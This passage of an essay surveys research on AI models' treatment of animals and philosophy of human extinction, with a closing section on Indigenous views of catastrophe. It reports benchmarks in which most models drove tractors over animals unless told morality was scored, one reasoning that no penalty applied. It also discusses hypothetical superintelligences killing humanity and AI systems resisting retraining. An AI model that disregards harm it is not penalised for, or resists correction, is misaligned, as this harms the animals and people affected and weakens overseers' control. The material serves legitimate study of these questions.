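Other researchers use AI to study how animals communicate. One group analysed nearly 9,000 sequences of clicks from sperm whales and found that the whales combine rhythm and tempo in far more ways than previously known. Nobody yet knows what the clicks mean. People might find an animal's distress harder to ignore if they could understand it, but hunters could use recorded calls to attract animals. The benefits to animals depend on someone paying for the work, whereas cheaper meat and copper already have buyers.

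### An AI that gives people what they want

In *AI Ethics and Value Alignment for Nonhuman Animals* (2021), Soenke Ziesche, who works on AI policy, argues that AI could threaten both the existence and the welfare of other animals. The paper concerns AI safety's usual aim of aligning AI with human values. A perfectly aligned system could still clear a rainforest or build more broiler sheds, because people want cheap food and most of them give animals little weight. Animals would therefore have no more protection from such a system than they have from humans. Ziesche considers it speciesist to leave animals' values out of this aim.

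In a later talk, Ziesche (2023) divided alignment into three tasks: extracting values, aggregating them and instilling them into AI systems. The first two are especially hard with animals. Researchers cannot ask a hen what she values, but they can measure how much she wants a nest by how heavy a door she will push to reach it. Aggregation is harder, because a fox's interests conflict with a rabbit's and there is no obvious way to weigh them against each other.

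Hagendorff, Bossert and colleagues (2022), in *Speciesist bias in AI*, object that Ziesche confuses individual animals with species. An AI told to protect every species could leave the broiler industry alone because chickens are so numerous. An AI told to reduce individual suffering might appal ecocentrists. The Los Angeles Times piece describes a hypothetical AI that spares wild animals from suffering by destroying ecosystems it considers nonessential.

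Ziesche, Peter Singer and others later defended a more modest rule in *AI Alignment*, a paper on the case for including animals. They argue that we should prevent harm to animals when doing so requires no significant sacrifice. This avoids most of the problem of aggregation because nobody has to decide how many rabbits a fox is worth. The rule would forbid an AI to kill a pig just to save a few seconds. Researchers have tested whether current systems follow it.

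### What AI systems learn about animals

AI models learn from what people write and photograph, so they can pick up human attitudes to animals without anyone intending it. Hagendorff and colleagues found speciesist patterns in image recognition, language models and recommender systems. The training photographs for image recognition misrepresented how farmed animals live, and language models associated these animals with negative words. *Speciesism in Natural Language Processing Research* (2024) reports that OpenAI's GPT models did not reject speciesist practices, although developers had trained them to avoid content harmful to people.

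*Speciesism in AI* (Jotautaitė, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 models on 1,003 statements, such as praise for a pigskin jacket or a passion for pheasant hunting. On average, the models classed 86 per cent of the statements as speciesist but only 34 per cent as morally wrong. They condemned fur most often and meat least often, as many Western people do. In a separate test, four models approved of or went along with 59 per cent of prompts about killing, processing or eating pigs, cows and chickens, but refused 95 per cent when the animals were cats, dogs or dolphins. AnimalHarmBench, another test from 2025, measures whether models' answers could contribute to harming animals, using both invented questions and questions from Reddit.

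A person who sees nothing wrong with eating meat would not regard the 34 per cent as a failure. The difference between the models' answers about pigs and dogs is stronger evidence of a problem, because it is hard to justify by what the animals can feel or do. These tests record only what models say, but newer ones give the models tasks to carry out.

In *Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight*, Brazilek, Christoph and colleagues (2026) had ten models book outings for imaginary customers. One customer wanted an authentic cultural spectacle in Seville, and the model could choose a bullfight, a flamenco show or several other outings. Across 13 such requests, a model choosing at random would have avoided exploiting animals 65 per cent of the time. The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, avoided it 64.7 per cent of the time, and the two worst, GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2, only 19 per cent.

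The researchers had made the harmful outing the closest match to each request, so a low score may only mean that the model gave customers what they asked for. They did not test human travel agents, who might have done the same. But Ziesche expects harm to happen in this way, when a system obeys a customer who never thought about the bull. When the researchers told the models that they worked for a company that cared about animals, scores rose by an average of 48 percentage points.

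*HarvestBench* (Brazilek, Tidmarsh and colleagues, 2026) tests whether AI models will use extra fuel to spare an animal. Nine models drove tractors in a computer game, with the goal of collecting as much corn as they could. When an animal was in the way, the tractor stopped and the model chose whether to drive over it or go around it. Driving over it used no extra fuel, while going around it usually used 2 units out of about 200. Every tractor had enough fuel to finish the harvest without killing anything. In one version, the instructions said that the game would also score the models on whether they behaved as a moral agent, while the other version did not mention morality.

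| Model | Animals run over with the moral instruction | Animals run over without it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.4% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.9% | 84.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.4% | 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.5% | 98.4% |
| GPT-5 mini | 5.4% | 91.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 17.8% | No comparable result |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 38.7% | 100% |
| Mistral Small | 88.8% | 92.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 98.8% | 98.8% |

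The models almost never hit rocks, which damaged the tractor, so they were able to use the controls. About a fifth of the detours had no downside, and some models still drove over animals in those cases. Without the moral instruction, DeepSeek's model considered whether it should avoid a pig, noted that the instructions included no penalty, and drove on.

A person playing a computer game might also run over pigs to win, though the models were told to act as if the shift were real. They were also told that driving over anything except a rock carried no penalty, which may have encouraged them to run over animals. Adding four points about how the tractor worked made the moral instruction less effective. Claude Sonnet 5 went from running over about 3 per cent of animals to 18 per cent, and Gemini 2.5 Flash went from 4 to 39 per cent. An AI on a real farm would have many pages of such operating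 instructions.

Compassion Aligned Machine Learning, a group that tries to make AI more compassionate towards animals, took part in both the travel and tractor tests. Both use automatic scoring, which leaves little room for the researchers' opinions to affect the results, but the researchers still chose the situations. Together, the tests suggest that current models can recognise harm to animals and often avoid it when asked, but that most disregard it otherwise.

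### Could AI make today's treatment of animals permanent?

Hagendorff and colleagues warn that machine learning is conservative, because it learns from past behaviour and because attitudes are harder to change once people have built them into technology. If people ask AI what is normal, and later models are trained on its answers, old attitudes could outlast the generation that held them. Governments or companies might also use AI to stop activists from challenging the meat industry. Either would be a step towards value lock-in.

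Laws that protect animals, such as the European ban on battery cages, followed long campaigns to change people's minds. If lock-in kept such campaigns from succeeding, the treatment of animals might never improve. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, also raise the possibility that people will take animals to other planets, where the same treatment could affect far more of them.

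For now, the values of AI models are easy to change. Brazilek and Tidmarsh trained a small model on documents that favoured compassion for animals, and it scored 77 per cent on their test of moral reasoning about animals. A model trained on questions and answers instead scored 40 per cent. After both were trained on 5,000 ordinary examples unrelated to animals, each scored about 52 per cent. *Assert, don't describe* (2026) finds that even the wording of training text can shift a model's position on animal welfare.

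This makes it hard to teach models lasting concern for animals, but also easy to correct their indifference. Bad values are unlikely to become permanent just because today's models have learned them. For that to happen, someone would have to control the training of future systems and prevent anyone from changing it, or the systems themselves would have to resist retraining.

### From discounting animals to discounting humans

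The fear that Rise for Animals raised, that an AI could extend people's disregard for animals to humans, resembles an idea of Immanuel Kant's. He did not think animals mattered for their own sake, but he opposed cruelty to them because it would weaken people's compassion for each other. In the case of AI, four things would have to happen:

1. The system learns from people that less intelligent beings deserve less consideration.
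2. It comes to see humans as the less intelligent beings.
3. It acts on this rule despite its training to protect people.
4. It gains enough power for this to matter.

There is some evidence that models give weight to intelligence. Jotautaitė and colleagues asked seven models who should receive a single dose of life-saving medicine. When a human and a chimpanzee had equal mental abilities, all seven were neutral. When the chimpanzee was more capable, five favoured it, while human participants in an earlier study had still favoured the human. Most models also favoured a more capable person over a less capable one, more strongly than people do. However, the questions drew attention to mental ability, which may have led the models to give it more weight than they otherwise would.

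Other results suggest that models learn particular human customs rather than a general rule about intelligence. They treat pigs and dogs very differently, although the two have similar abilities. In *HarvestBench*, every model ran over wild boars more often than pigs, even though they are essentially the same animal. Brazilek and colleagues suspect that the pigs seemed more valuable because they belonged to a farmer. Learning to protect property would not in itself lead a system to value humans less.

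None of these tests required a model to compare itself with humans, so they provide no evidence that an AI would place itself above people. Another of the 2025 tests does provide evidence about whether an AI would put humans below animals. Models had to choose which of two sinking boats to rescue, and they almost always saved one human over as many as 100 dogs or pigs. They favoured humans more strongly than human adults did, and much more strongly than children did. An AI's power to harm humanity depends on its capabilities, not on its attitude to animals.

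Even if each of the four steps had a one in two chance of following from the one before, all four would happen only one time in sixteen. These odds are illustrative, since nobody has measured them. A one in sixteen chance of human extinction would still be far too high to ignore.

There is also some evidence that concern for animals and concern for humans are connected. When Brazilek and Tidmarsh trained their model on documents about animal welfare, its compassion for people also increased, although the documents never mentioned humans. It scored higher than a model trained on documents about urban density, and the difference remained after further training. But the study used one small model and a test of only 15 questions.

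Seawell, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Helpfulness Hurts*, gave a similar model further training in either general helpfulness or computer programming. In English, the helpful version scored far lower than the programming version on compassion for animals (36 per cent against 65) and on wider moral reasoning (46 against 72). When the researchers added questions in Hindi and Malay, the difference in wider moral reasoning disappeared, but in other languages the helpful version still scored lower on compassion for animals. So compassion for animals and wider moral reasoning can change together, but do not always.

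A developer could reply that training can teach a system to protect people without teaching it to care about animals. Current models are evidence for this, since they strongly favour humans and still run over pigs. Many people also eat meat and are kind to each other. Kant's worry could still apply to a more capable system that noticed the inconsistency and tried to resolve it, but such a system might just as well decide to treat animals better. Brazilek and Tidmarsh made a model care more about animals and found that it also cared more about people. To support the fear, someone would need to show that a model trained to care less about animals then treated people worse.

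## Is the loss of humanity a different kind of loss from the loss of another species?

When researchers asked AI models to choose between saving one person and saving 100 dogs, both species would have survived either way. Many people think extinction is worse than the deaths alone because no members of the species are left. If that were true only of human extinction, an AI that killed everyone would cause a different kind of loss from the extinction of the dodo or the passenger pigeon.

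### Going extinct and being extinct

Torres, who has called superintelligence an environmental risk, asked in 2025 why it would be bad if a superintelligence killed everybody, though Torres doubts this will happen. Torres distinguishes going extinct, the process in which the last people die, from being extinct, the state afterwards. The difference is like that between dying and being dead. Some people fear a painful death but do not mind the thought of no longer existing, while others dread both.

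Nearly everyone agrees that going extinct would be bad for humanity if it involved suffering or early deaths. An equivalence view holds that the process of going extinct is the only thing that can make extinction bad. A further-loss view holds that being extinct would also be bad, because of what the world would then lack. Pro-extinctionists think being extinct would be better than continuing to exist, though nearly all of them oppose killing anyone to bring it about. The philosopher David Benatar, who believes that coming into existence is always a harm, accepts extinction only if it happens because people choose not to have children. Others want humans to die out for the sake of the rest of nature.

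These views differ most clearly when nobody is killed. Torres imagines a superintelligence that persuades everyone, by good arguments and without pressure, to stop having children, so that humanity dies out over about 120 years. Equivalence theorists would see nothing bad in this, while further-loss theorists would see a disaster. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick called a universal refusal to have children "the greatest of conceivable crimes". If the superintelligence used drones and engineered diseases instead, all three groups would condemn the killing and disagree only about the world without humans that followed. If it killed everyone instantly and without warning, equivalence theorists would disagree among themselves, because some follow Epicurus in thinking that death does not harm the person who dies.

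Torres mostly holds an equivalence view but does not think it makes extinction a small matter. In ordinary disasters, people comfort each other with the thought that it is not the end of the world. The last generation could not do this, and the philosopher Samuel Scheffler argues that many people would lose interest in much of what had given their lives value. Human extinction could therefore involve a form of suffering that Martha, the last passenger pigeon, did not experience, because she could not know she was the last. But this suffering is part of the process of going extinct, and a sudden enough death would prevent it.

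### The last one per cent

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the British philosopher Derek Parfit compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of people, and a nuclear war that kills everybody. With a population of 8 billion, the first war would kill 7.92 billion people, and the second would also kill the remaining 80 million. Counting only deaths, the difference between peace and the first war is 99 times as large as the difference between the two wars.

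Parfit expected most people to find the first step worse, but he thought the second was much worse, because 80 million survivors could rebuild and have descendants for a very long time. A year earlier, the astronomer Carl Sagan had estimated how many future people would never live if humanity died out. He assumed that humanity would otherwise last another ten million years with a steady population and that each person would live for 100 years. That allows for 100,000 successive lifetimes, and his total was 500 trillion people. With 8 billion people alive at any time, the total is 800 trillion. If each missing life counts as much as a death, the second step is about 100,000 times as bad as the first.

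The argument holds over periods much shorter than ten million years. The second step becomes the larger one once the missing lives outweigh 7.84 billion deaths, which takes about a century at the present population. If a missing life counted for only a hundredth as much as a death, it would take about 9,800 years, which is still short compared with the 300,000 years our species has existed.

It does depend on the survivors recovering. If they had only an even chance of recovering, the war that killed 99 per cent would prevent an expected 400 trillion future lives, and killing the survivors would prevent the other 400 trillion. The two steps would be almost equally bad, with the first slightly worse because it includes more deaths.

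Equivalence theorists think the last 80 million deaths only add more of the harm the war had already done. Torres told the AMA Journal of Ethics (2025) that there is no discontinuity between the deaths of 99 and 100 per cent of humanity, and that preventing extinction should therefore not take strong priority over problems such as poverty or factory farming. Further-loss theorists think the last deaths differ in kind, because they also cause a loss that did not exist while anyone survived.

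However, whether extinction is a different kind of loss depends on what is lost besides the people killed. Suppose a war left 80 million survivors, and the population took 1,000 years to climb steadily back to 8 billion. About 40 billion people who would have lived during that time never would. A war that killed everyone would also prevent future lives, but 800 trillion of them. Someone who cares only about the number of lives should see even this gap as a difference in degree. Extinction is a different kind of loss only if it ends something that a small group of survivors could have kept going.

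Most people do not share Parfit's judgement at first. *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019) used a similar comparison, in which the smaller catastrophe killed 80 per cent of people. Of the 213 British participants who ranked no catastrophe best and extinction worst, as expected, only 23 per cent thought the difference between the smaller catastrophe and extinction was greater than the difference between no catastrophe and the smaller one. The figure was 50 per cent in a group told to consider the long-term consequences, and 77 per cent in a group told that the survivors' descendants would have a long and wonderful future.

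These people may still have believed in a further loss. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) surveyed people in the United States and China for *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*. In both countries, nearly 70 per cent said extinction within the next century would be bad. The reasons participants endorsed most strongly were the loss of all human progress, a failure in our duty to future generations, and the pain of the people dying. Only the last fits an equivalence view. Many people seem to believe in a further loss but give it less weight than billions of deaths.

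### What would an empty world lack?

Mogensen points out in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* that billions of people will die even if humanity survives, many of them horribly and too young. But in that case, other people will outlive them. An equivalence theorist can answer that extinction would make people die sooner. If the average person has forty years left, killing 8 billion people destroys 320 billion years of life. This is a good answer if extinction comes through mass killing, but it does not explain why so many people would also regret humanity ending painlessly because people stopped having children.

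*Future lives.* One explanation is that good lives make the world better, so it is bad if they never happen. Peter Singer, Nick Beckstead and Matthew Wage argued in 2013 that the absence of future generations would be by far the worst thing about human extinction, worse than billions of painful deaths. Some writers estimate far more future lives than Sagan did by including people who might live in other galaxies or as computer simulations.

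The usual objection to counting missing future lives as a loss is that nobody suffers by never existing. A couple who decide against a third child have not harmed that child, because there is no child. If the missing life is still a loss, the couple had some moral reason to have the child, which many people find hard to believe. In an earlier part of the study by Schubert and colleagues, Americans rated whether a happy person coming into existence makes the world better, on a scale from 1 to 7. The average was 4.45, barely above the neutral point of 4.

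People work on some projects that no single generation can complete, such as a full scientific theory of the universe or a world without war. A researcher who dies halfway through a long study can hope that a colleague will finish it, but if everyone died, no one would be left to do so. Scheffler adds that valuing something partly means wanting it to last, and that dancing, jokes and family celebrations would end with the people who take part in them.

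An unfinished project disappoints only people who are alive to care about it, and after extinction there would be none. Defenders of the argument from unfinished projects therefore have to say that the failure is bad even though nobody minds it. People can also abandon a project while humanity survives. If the whole world lost interest in physics next year, the theory of the universe would remain unfinished, but few would call this a catastrophe on the scale of extinction.

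On another view, which Mogensen attributes to G. A. Cohen and Johann Frick among others, humanity itself is a valuable thing that we should conserve, much as people conserve an old building even if they could put up a better one. This view doesn't rely on counting lives, so it does not imply that a bigger population is always better. Fanciullo, in *Why prevent human extinction?*, argues against counting such a value in addition to the welfare of future people. The view is awkward for anyone who wants to set humans apart, because people give very similar reasons for conserving tigers.

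A moral agent is a being that can act because something is right, or refrain because it is wrong, and can therefore be responsible for what it does. A baby or a dog can have moral status without being a moral agent. The philosopher Hans Jonas called humans "the foothold for a moral universe in the physical world", and concluded that nobody may act in a way that destroys the future possibility of such life. Ord makes a related argument that if there is no other intelligent life, humans may be the only moral agents that will ever exist, and after their extinction nothing could ever again be done because it was right.

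### The contractualist objection

In *What's wrong with human extinction?* (2017), Elizabeth Finneron-Burns tests reasons like these against contractualism, T. M. Scanlon's theory that an act is wrong if it violates a principle that nobody could reasonably reject. To reject a principle, a person has to show what it would do to somebody. The four possible reasons she considers are that extinction would prevent millions of people from being born, end rational life and civilisation, cause living people pain or death, and traumatise them psychologically.

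She accepts only the last two, because neither people who never exist nor civilisation itself has a point of view from which to object. The loss of civilisation matters only through its effect on people who mourn it or depend on it. On her account, a company that recklessly released a lethal AI would wrong each of the 8 billion people it killed, and would also wrong those who spent their last weeks in despair, but it would do no further wrong by ending the species. If everyone freely chose to have no children, and nobody suffered for it, nobody would have done anything wrong.

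Some philosophers reply that contractualism does not itself rule out claims by possible people, and that Finneron-Burns has assumed they cannot have any. Her conclusion is also only about wrongness, and something can be bad without wronging anyone, as an asteroid strike can. A person can accept her account of what we owe each other and still believe that a universe without thought would be poorer. But that person cannot also say that causing extinction wrongs anyone beyond those who live through it.

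### Does every species carry a further loss?

The environmental philosopher Holmes Rolston thinks so in *Duties to Endangered Species* (1995). His example is Chapman's rhododendron, a rare shrub of the south-eastern United States. When one plant dies, another grows, and this turnover helps the species adapt as the forest changes, but it stops when the last plant dies. Rolston calls extinction "a kind of superkilling" because it destroys a form of life as well as individuals.

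Rolston argues that a species is a real lineage, not just a label that biologists attach to similar organisms, so its extinction is a loss beyond the deaths of its members. The lineage may last for millions of years, while each plant or animal carries it for a short time. He compares the way a species persists through reproduction to the way an organism resists death. He believes that most such forms of life are good in themselves, whether or not they are useful to people. Hardly anyone would miss the tidal shore beggar's-tick, an endangered relative of a common weed, but Rolston holds that humans have a duty not to wipe it out. He allows that other considerations can override such duties, as with pests and disease organisms.

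The boundary between species is not always clear. Botanists disagree about whether two rare mallows, one in Illinois and one in Virginia, are separate species. If they are, losing the Virginia plants would be what Rolston calls a superkilling, the killing of a whole species, rather than the loss of a local population. Rolston replies that mountains also have vague edges and are still real. That answers the charge that species are inventions, but it is strange for so great a wrong to depend on a classification that botanists could revise.

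Peter Singer and Tom Regan, two of the most influential philosophers of animal ethics, reject the idea that a species can be wronged. Singer holds that only beings that can feel matter morally in their own right, and a species cannot feel. Regan argues in *The Case for Animal Rights* (1983) that rights belong to individuals whose lives can go well or badly for them, so an animal gains no extra right by being one of the last of its kind.

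Rolston admits that a species does not care about anything and that nobody can directly help or hurt it. He thinks this shows that ethics has focused too much on individuals. But his own work helps to show a weakness in his comparison between a species and an organism. Elsewhere, he describes the organism as a model of cooperation, in which the heart works with the liver and the leaves with the rest of the plant. The members of a species are not organised like this. Two pigeons may compete for the same nest site, and neither is trying to preserve pigeons. When we say that the species defends itself, we are describing what many separate birds achieve while raising their own chicks.

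Rolston's view therefore rests on a judgement of value that an individualist can reject. Lineages may still have value, since a thing can be valuable without having interests, as a painting is. Conservationists often share Rolston's view but have trouble defending it. In *What is the value of a species?*, written for the Effective Altruism Forum, a conservationist concedes that few in the profession can adequately explain why species should come before individual animals, even though conservationists sometimes kill animals to save a species.

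Many people appear to agree with Rolston at least in part. When Schubert and colleagues replaced the people in their catastrophes with zebras, the share of participants who judged the final step to be the greater one rose from 23 to 44 per cent in Britain and from 19 to 35 per cent in the United States. Participants were comparing two steps within the same species, so this need not mean that they value the survival of zebras more than the survival of humanity. The researchers think participants felt less for the individual zebras, so the loss of the species counted for more in the comparison. But if people believed that extinction brings a further loss only when the species is human, hardly anyone should have chosen the final step for zebras.

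### The pigeon and the human

The passenger pigeon went from billions of birds to none, so it is a fair test of what each view implies.

| What matters | End of the passenger pigeon | End of humanity |
|---|---|---|
| Only suffering and early death (equivalence view) | Billions of birds killed; Martha's death adds one more | 8 billion people killed, with added despair if they know they are the last |
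| Future lives | A loss if the birds' lives were good and no other animals took their place | A loss, perhaps of hundreds of trillions of lives |
| Unfinished projects | No loss of this sort | Science, art and traditions end |
| The lineage (Rolston) | A form of life ends | A form of life ends |
| Wrongs to individuals (Regan, Finneron-Burns on humans) | At most, a wrong to each bird | A wrong to each person |
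| Moral agency | No loss of this sort | Perhaps the last moral agents are gone |
| No more pain (Benatar) | An improvement, though the killing was bad | An improvement, though the killing was bad |

The views also disagree about when the worst of the passenger pigeon's loss happened. For an individualist, the great harm was the slaughter of the 1870s, and the death of Martha, an old bird in a zoo, in September 1914 was unimportant. Rolston would date the loss of the species between the two. He thinks that a zoo holds a collection of individuals cut off from the habitat that made them what they are, so little of the form of life remained once the wild flocks had gone. Similarly, if the last human were an old man in a sealed bunker, humanity would not yet be extinct, but almost everything that further-loss theorists want to save would already be lost.

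The extinction of another species can also prevent billions of future lives, so the two losses differ less in this respect than one might conclude from Parfit's numbers. If the passenger pigeon population had stayed at three billion and each bird had lived for five years, about 67 billion more would have existed between 1914 and 2026. Singer's reason for regretting the absence of future people would apply to these birds too, if their lives were worth living. But other animals ate the acorns that the pigeons would have eaten, so the total number of animal lives may not have fallen, and it isn't clear that the lives lost were better than the lives gained.

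Unfinished projects seem to be a clearer difference. Human extinction would end work that people expected later generations to complete, and nobody thinks pigeons have projects like that. Some animals do inherit traditions, though. Young sperm whales learn their group's patterns of clicks from adults, and these patterns would be lost if the whales died out. Such traditions are not projects in the full sense, since no whale seems to be aiming at a result centuries away. But someone who values traditions for their own sake would still think the extinction of a whale species is bad for some of the same reasons that human extinction is.

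If Rolston is right, humans are not the only species whose extinction involves a loss beyond the deaths of individuals. One could still say that the loss of humanity is larger. To call it a different kind of loss, one would have to point to something more specific to humans, and moral agency is the best candidate.

### Why would the loss of moral agents matter, and to whom?

The loss of moral agents could not matter to the agents themselves, since none would be left. Before extinction, people might grieve that nobody would ever again keep a promise or protect a stranger, but Finneron-Burns can already count that grief as psychological trauma.

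The loss of humanity could matter to other animals. Only moral agents pass welfare laws, stop whaling out of conscience or spend years trapping rats to save a ground-nesting bird, and no other species could deflect an asteroid. Without humans, animals would lose these protections, but chickens would no longer be kept in sheds. The value of moral agency to animals depends on how the agents behave, and humanity's record suggests that hens would lose little. The balance could change if people treated animals far better in future, so the loss to animals might consist largely of protection that humans have not yet given.

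Jonas and Ord think it is good that the universe contains beings who can act for moral reasons, even if nobody else benefits. They have a point, since a world with lions and no people has suffering but no justice or mercy. But that world also has no injustice or cruelty in the moral sense, so anyone who holds this view has to explain why it is good overall to have beings who can do wrong as well as right. One answer is that freely choosing to do right has a value that the wrongs do not cancel, which is a coherent belief, though no fact about the universe requires anyone to accept it.

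This answer also relies on the kind of value that Singer and Regan reject in Rolston. Since neither a species nor the universe can mind a loss, anyone who dismisses the loss of the rhododendron because no one suffers from it must also dismiss the loss of the moral universe. Someone who accepts that moral agency has value without being valuable to anyone in particular can still deny that the rhododendron has such value, but saying that plants do not care is not enough. They need an argument about what makes agency special.

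Rolston agrees that only humans have moral agency, calling them the "sole moral species", but he sees this as a reason for humans to look after other species. He finds it a paradox that the one species capable of morality should act only in its collective self-interest. Being able to recognise duties does not by itself make a creature's survival more valuable, just as a judge's powers and responsibilities do not make the judge's life worth more than the defendant's.

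Even if losing all moral agents would be a different kind of loss, human extinction would not necessarily cause it. Neanderthals cared for injured companions and may well have been moral agents. When they disappeared about 40,000 years ago, perhaps partly because of our ancestors, moral agency survived because our ancestors had it too. Ord describes the loss of the last moral agents, and humans would be the last only if there are none elsewhere and no other species develops moral agency later. Some researchers see the beginnings of it in the empathy of apes and elephants. If they are right, losing humanity would still be a much greater loss than losing another species, but the difference would be partly one of degree.

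The kind of loss also depends on what the machine can do. That matters more here than whether we call it part of humanity. Ord's "rightful heirs" of humanity could include artificial intelligences, and in *'Humanity'*, Finneron-Burns notes that philosophers don't clearly agree on what "humanity" means. A superintelligence might pursue its goal without any grasp of right and wrong, and then moral agency on Earth would end with the last person. But if it understood that killing people was wrong, could have refrained, and did it anyway, it would be a moral agent and a murderer. Moral agency would then survive the deaths of eight billion people, so the particular loss that Jonas feared would not have happened.

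## Have some peoples and lands already lived through such a catastrophe?

Philosophers who ask what would be lost if humans went extinct usually treat humanity as one group with one future. Some Indigenous writers and other scholars of colonialism object that many peoples have already lost most of their members, their land and the animals they lived with, and that some nations have no surviving members. They argue that only people who haven't suffered such losses would call an AI catastrophe unprecedented.

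### Genocide as a local event

Critics usually target Bostrom's 2002 paper, which classes genocide as a terminal but local disaster. His example is the annihilation of a people, and he adds in brackets that "this happened to several Indian nations". He then lists the world wars, smallpox, the Black Death and AIDS, and writes that even the worst of these are "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life" from the perspective of humankind as a whole. He argues that they did not significantly affect the total amount of human suffering or happiness, or determine the long-term fate of the species.

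In *Endgame Philosophy*, the first chapter of *Calamity Theory*, Schuster and Woods (2021) find this callous. They complain that no event in recorded history meets Bostrom's threshold, and that nobody would be left to confirm that a future event had met it. They also think genocide fits his definition better than he allows. People who commit genocide want to remove a way of being human from the Earth for good, which sounds like a permanent loss of some of humanity's potential.

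Whether the end of a nation is a drastic loss of potential depends on what potential means. Losing one nation among thousands may do little to change what humanity as a whole could still achieve, but if potential includes the different ways people can live, speak and understand the world, each loss is permanent. Schuster and Woods quote the activist Winona LaDuke, who counts more than 2,000 Indigenous nations that have gone extinct in the western hemisphere.

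The word "ripples" is hard to defend even by a simple count of people. The Potawatomi philosopher Kyle Whyte, in *Indigenous science (fiction) for the Anthropocene* (2018), quotes an estimate of 50 million Indigenous people lost in the Americas. Roughly 500 million people were alive in 1500, so the loss was equal to about a tenth of humanity, or 800 million people today, though the deaths were spread over generations.

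In a 2013 paper, Bostrom printed a graph of world population on which he said the Holocaust and two world wars "scarcely register". The graph shows only that the total recovered, and the total can rise even as a people disappears. Bostrom does call the destruction of a people terminal for that people, so critics have a stronger case against his claim that such events made little difference overall.

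In a later interview with The Good Robot, *Transhumanism and Existential Risk with Josh Schuster and Derek Woods*, the two acknowledge that the field has widened since 2002 and that many researchers now study disasters well short of extinction, but they say popular discussion still follows the original model.

### The bison and the nations of the Plains

Around 1800, perhaps 30 million bison lived on the Great Plains of North America. The Lakota, Cheyenne, Kiowa, Comanche and other nations ate their meat and used their hides for clothing and shelter. Schlager Group's *Luther Standing Bear*, an introduction to a Lakota writer's account of the slaughter, describes hunting them as a spiritual practice as well. By the late 1880s, only about a thousand bison were left.

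Most of the killing took less than twenty years. *The End of the Buffalo Hunt* describes how professional hunters sold the hides to tanneries, but people also shot bison from boats to relieve boredom and paid to shoot them from moving trains. Drought, competition from horses and the Plains nations' trade in robes had probably already thinned the herds.

In the Medicine Lodge Treaty of 1867, the United States agreed that the southern nations could hunt south of the Arkansas River as long as there were enough bison to make it worthwhile. Hide hunters soon crossed the river, and the army did little to stop them. By killing the bison, the hunters also ended the nations' right to hunt there. According to American Heritage's *Prelude To War*, by the end of the Buffalo War of 1874–75 the army had subjugated the Cheyenne, Kiowa and Comanche, the bison had gone from the southern plains, and settlers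 could move freely into land from central Kansas to central Texas.

The effects on people lasted far longer than the war. *The Slaughter of the Bison and Reversal of Fortunes* (Feir, Gillezeau and Jones, 2024) compares Indigenous nations that had relied on bison with those that had not. People in the bison nations had been unusually tall by world standards, but this advantage disappeared among those born after the herds were gone. In the early 1900s, child mortality was 16 percentage points higher in these nations than in the others.

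Income per person has also remained 28 per cent lower, according to the 2022 working paper of the same study. Feir and colleagues find that a lack of credit made it harder for people to move or take up other work. Differences in farm productivity or self-government do not explain the gap, and neither does the Dawes Act, the 1887 law under which the government divided shared reservation land into private plots. The study's figures measure only the additional harm from losing the bison. They compare Indigenous nations with one another, so they leave out the harm from losing land, which nearly all of those nations suffered.

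The land changed too. Bison had kept the grassland varied by grazing it unevenly. They also rolled in the dust, making hollows that filled with rain and gave frogs somewhere to breed. Ranchers replaced the bison with cattle, and farmers ploughed up nearly all of the tallgrass prairie in the east.

A sentientist could count the dead bison, an economist the lost income and an ecologist the lost prairie, but these losses helped to cause one another. Hunger forced people onto reservations, and their removal opened the land to ploughing. Yet a few bison survived, so the species is not listed as extinct, and the slaughter was not an existential catastrophe because humanity survived.

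### An ancestor's dystopia

Whyte's people, the Potawatomi, belong to the Anishinaabe peoples of the Great Lakes. In the nineteenth century, the United States forced many of them to move to Kansas and Oklahoma, where the climate, plants and animals were different. Robin Kimmerer, a Potawatomi botanist, says today's climate change is forcing them to adapt "once again".

Whyte suspects that his Anishinaabe ancestors were surprised by settlers who claimed title to the land, tried to end the Anishinaabe seasonal way of life, dismissed women as leaders and saw no need to form ties of kinship. If someone had told those ancestors that their descendants would live under these people's government, often far from home and with little power to protect the land, they would have taken it for a dystopian story. The disasters that other people most fear from climate change, such as collapsing ecosystems,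 lost species and forced relocation, have already happened to many Indigenous peoples, for whom the present is not a stable time before a catastrophe.

Whyte accepts that his ancestors' world changed. The Anishinaabe tell their history as a long migration, and different institutions held authority at different times of the year. But the United States curtailed their collective agency, their power to decide together how to live and change.

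Whyte writes about climate change, but this point applies even more closely to AI. People could survive the arrival of a superintelligence and still permanently lose control of their future. The Potawatomi lost much of that control to other humans. Such losses affected only some peoples and may not be permanent, but they show that a group can survive and still lose most of what it valued.

Whyte also reports a view he often discusses with Preston Hardison, a policy analyst for the Tulalip Tribes: for many Indigenous peoples, losing local access to an important plant or animal through colonial rule is comparable to its extinction. The bison that survived in Yellowstone were of no use to a Comanche family in Oklahoma. Unlike extinction, though, lost access can be reversed, and some Plains nations have brought bison back to their reservations. In *Our Ancestors’ Dystopia Now*, Whyte (2016) describes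 Indigenous conservation as an effort to sustain particular plants and animals that have lived with particular communities for generations.

### Whose world would end?

In *Worlding beyond ‘the’ ‘end’ of ‘the world’*, Mitchell and Chaudhury (2020) ask whose world writers mean when they warn of its end. They examine influential books and articles on human extinction and global catastrophe, and conclude that the aim of this literature is to secure white futures rather than the future in general. They look for fairer futures in the work of Black and Indigenous people and other people of colour.

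One of their examples is a 2008 book chapter by the economist Robin Hanson. He reasoned that a hundred survivors of a global disaster could not run an industrial society, so it might make sense to stock a refuge with hunter-gatherers and subsistence farmers who knew how to live without one. Mitchell and Chaudhury accuse him of suggesting that people of colour be imprisoned and enslaved to restore whiteness. In *Bizarre Accusations*, Hanson replies that he meant to hire them and did not much care about their race. The passage they quote mentions no force, so the accusation of slavery fails. But Hanson values the foragers for helping humanity return to farming and industry, while a forager might consider a world of foragers a full recovery.

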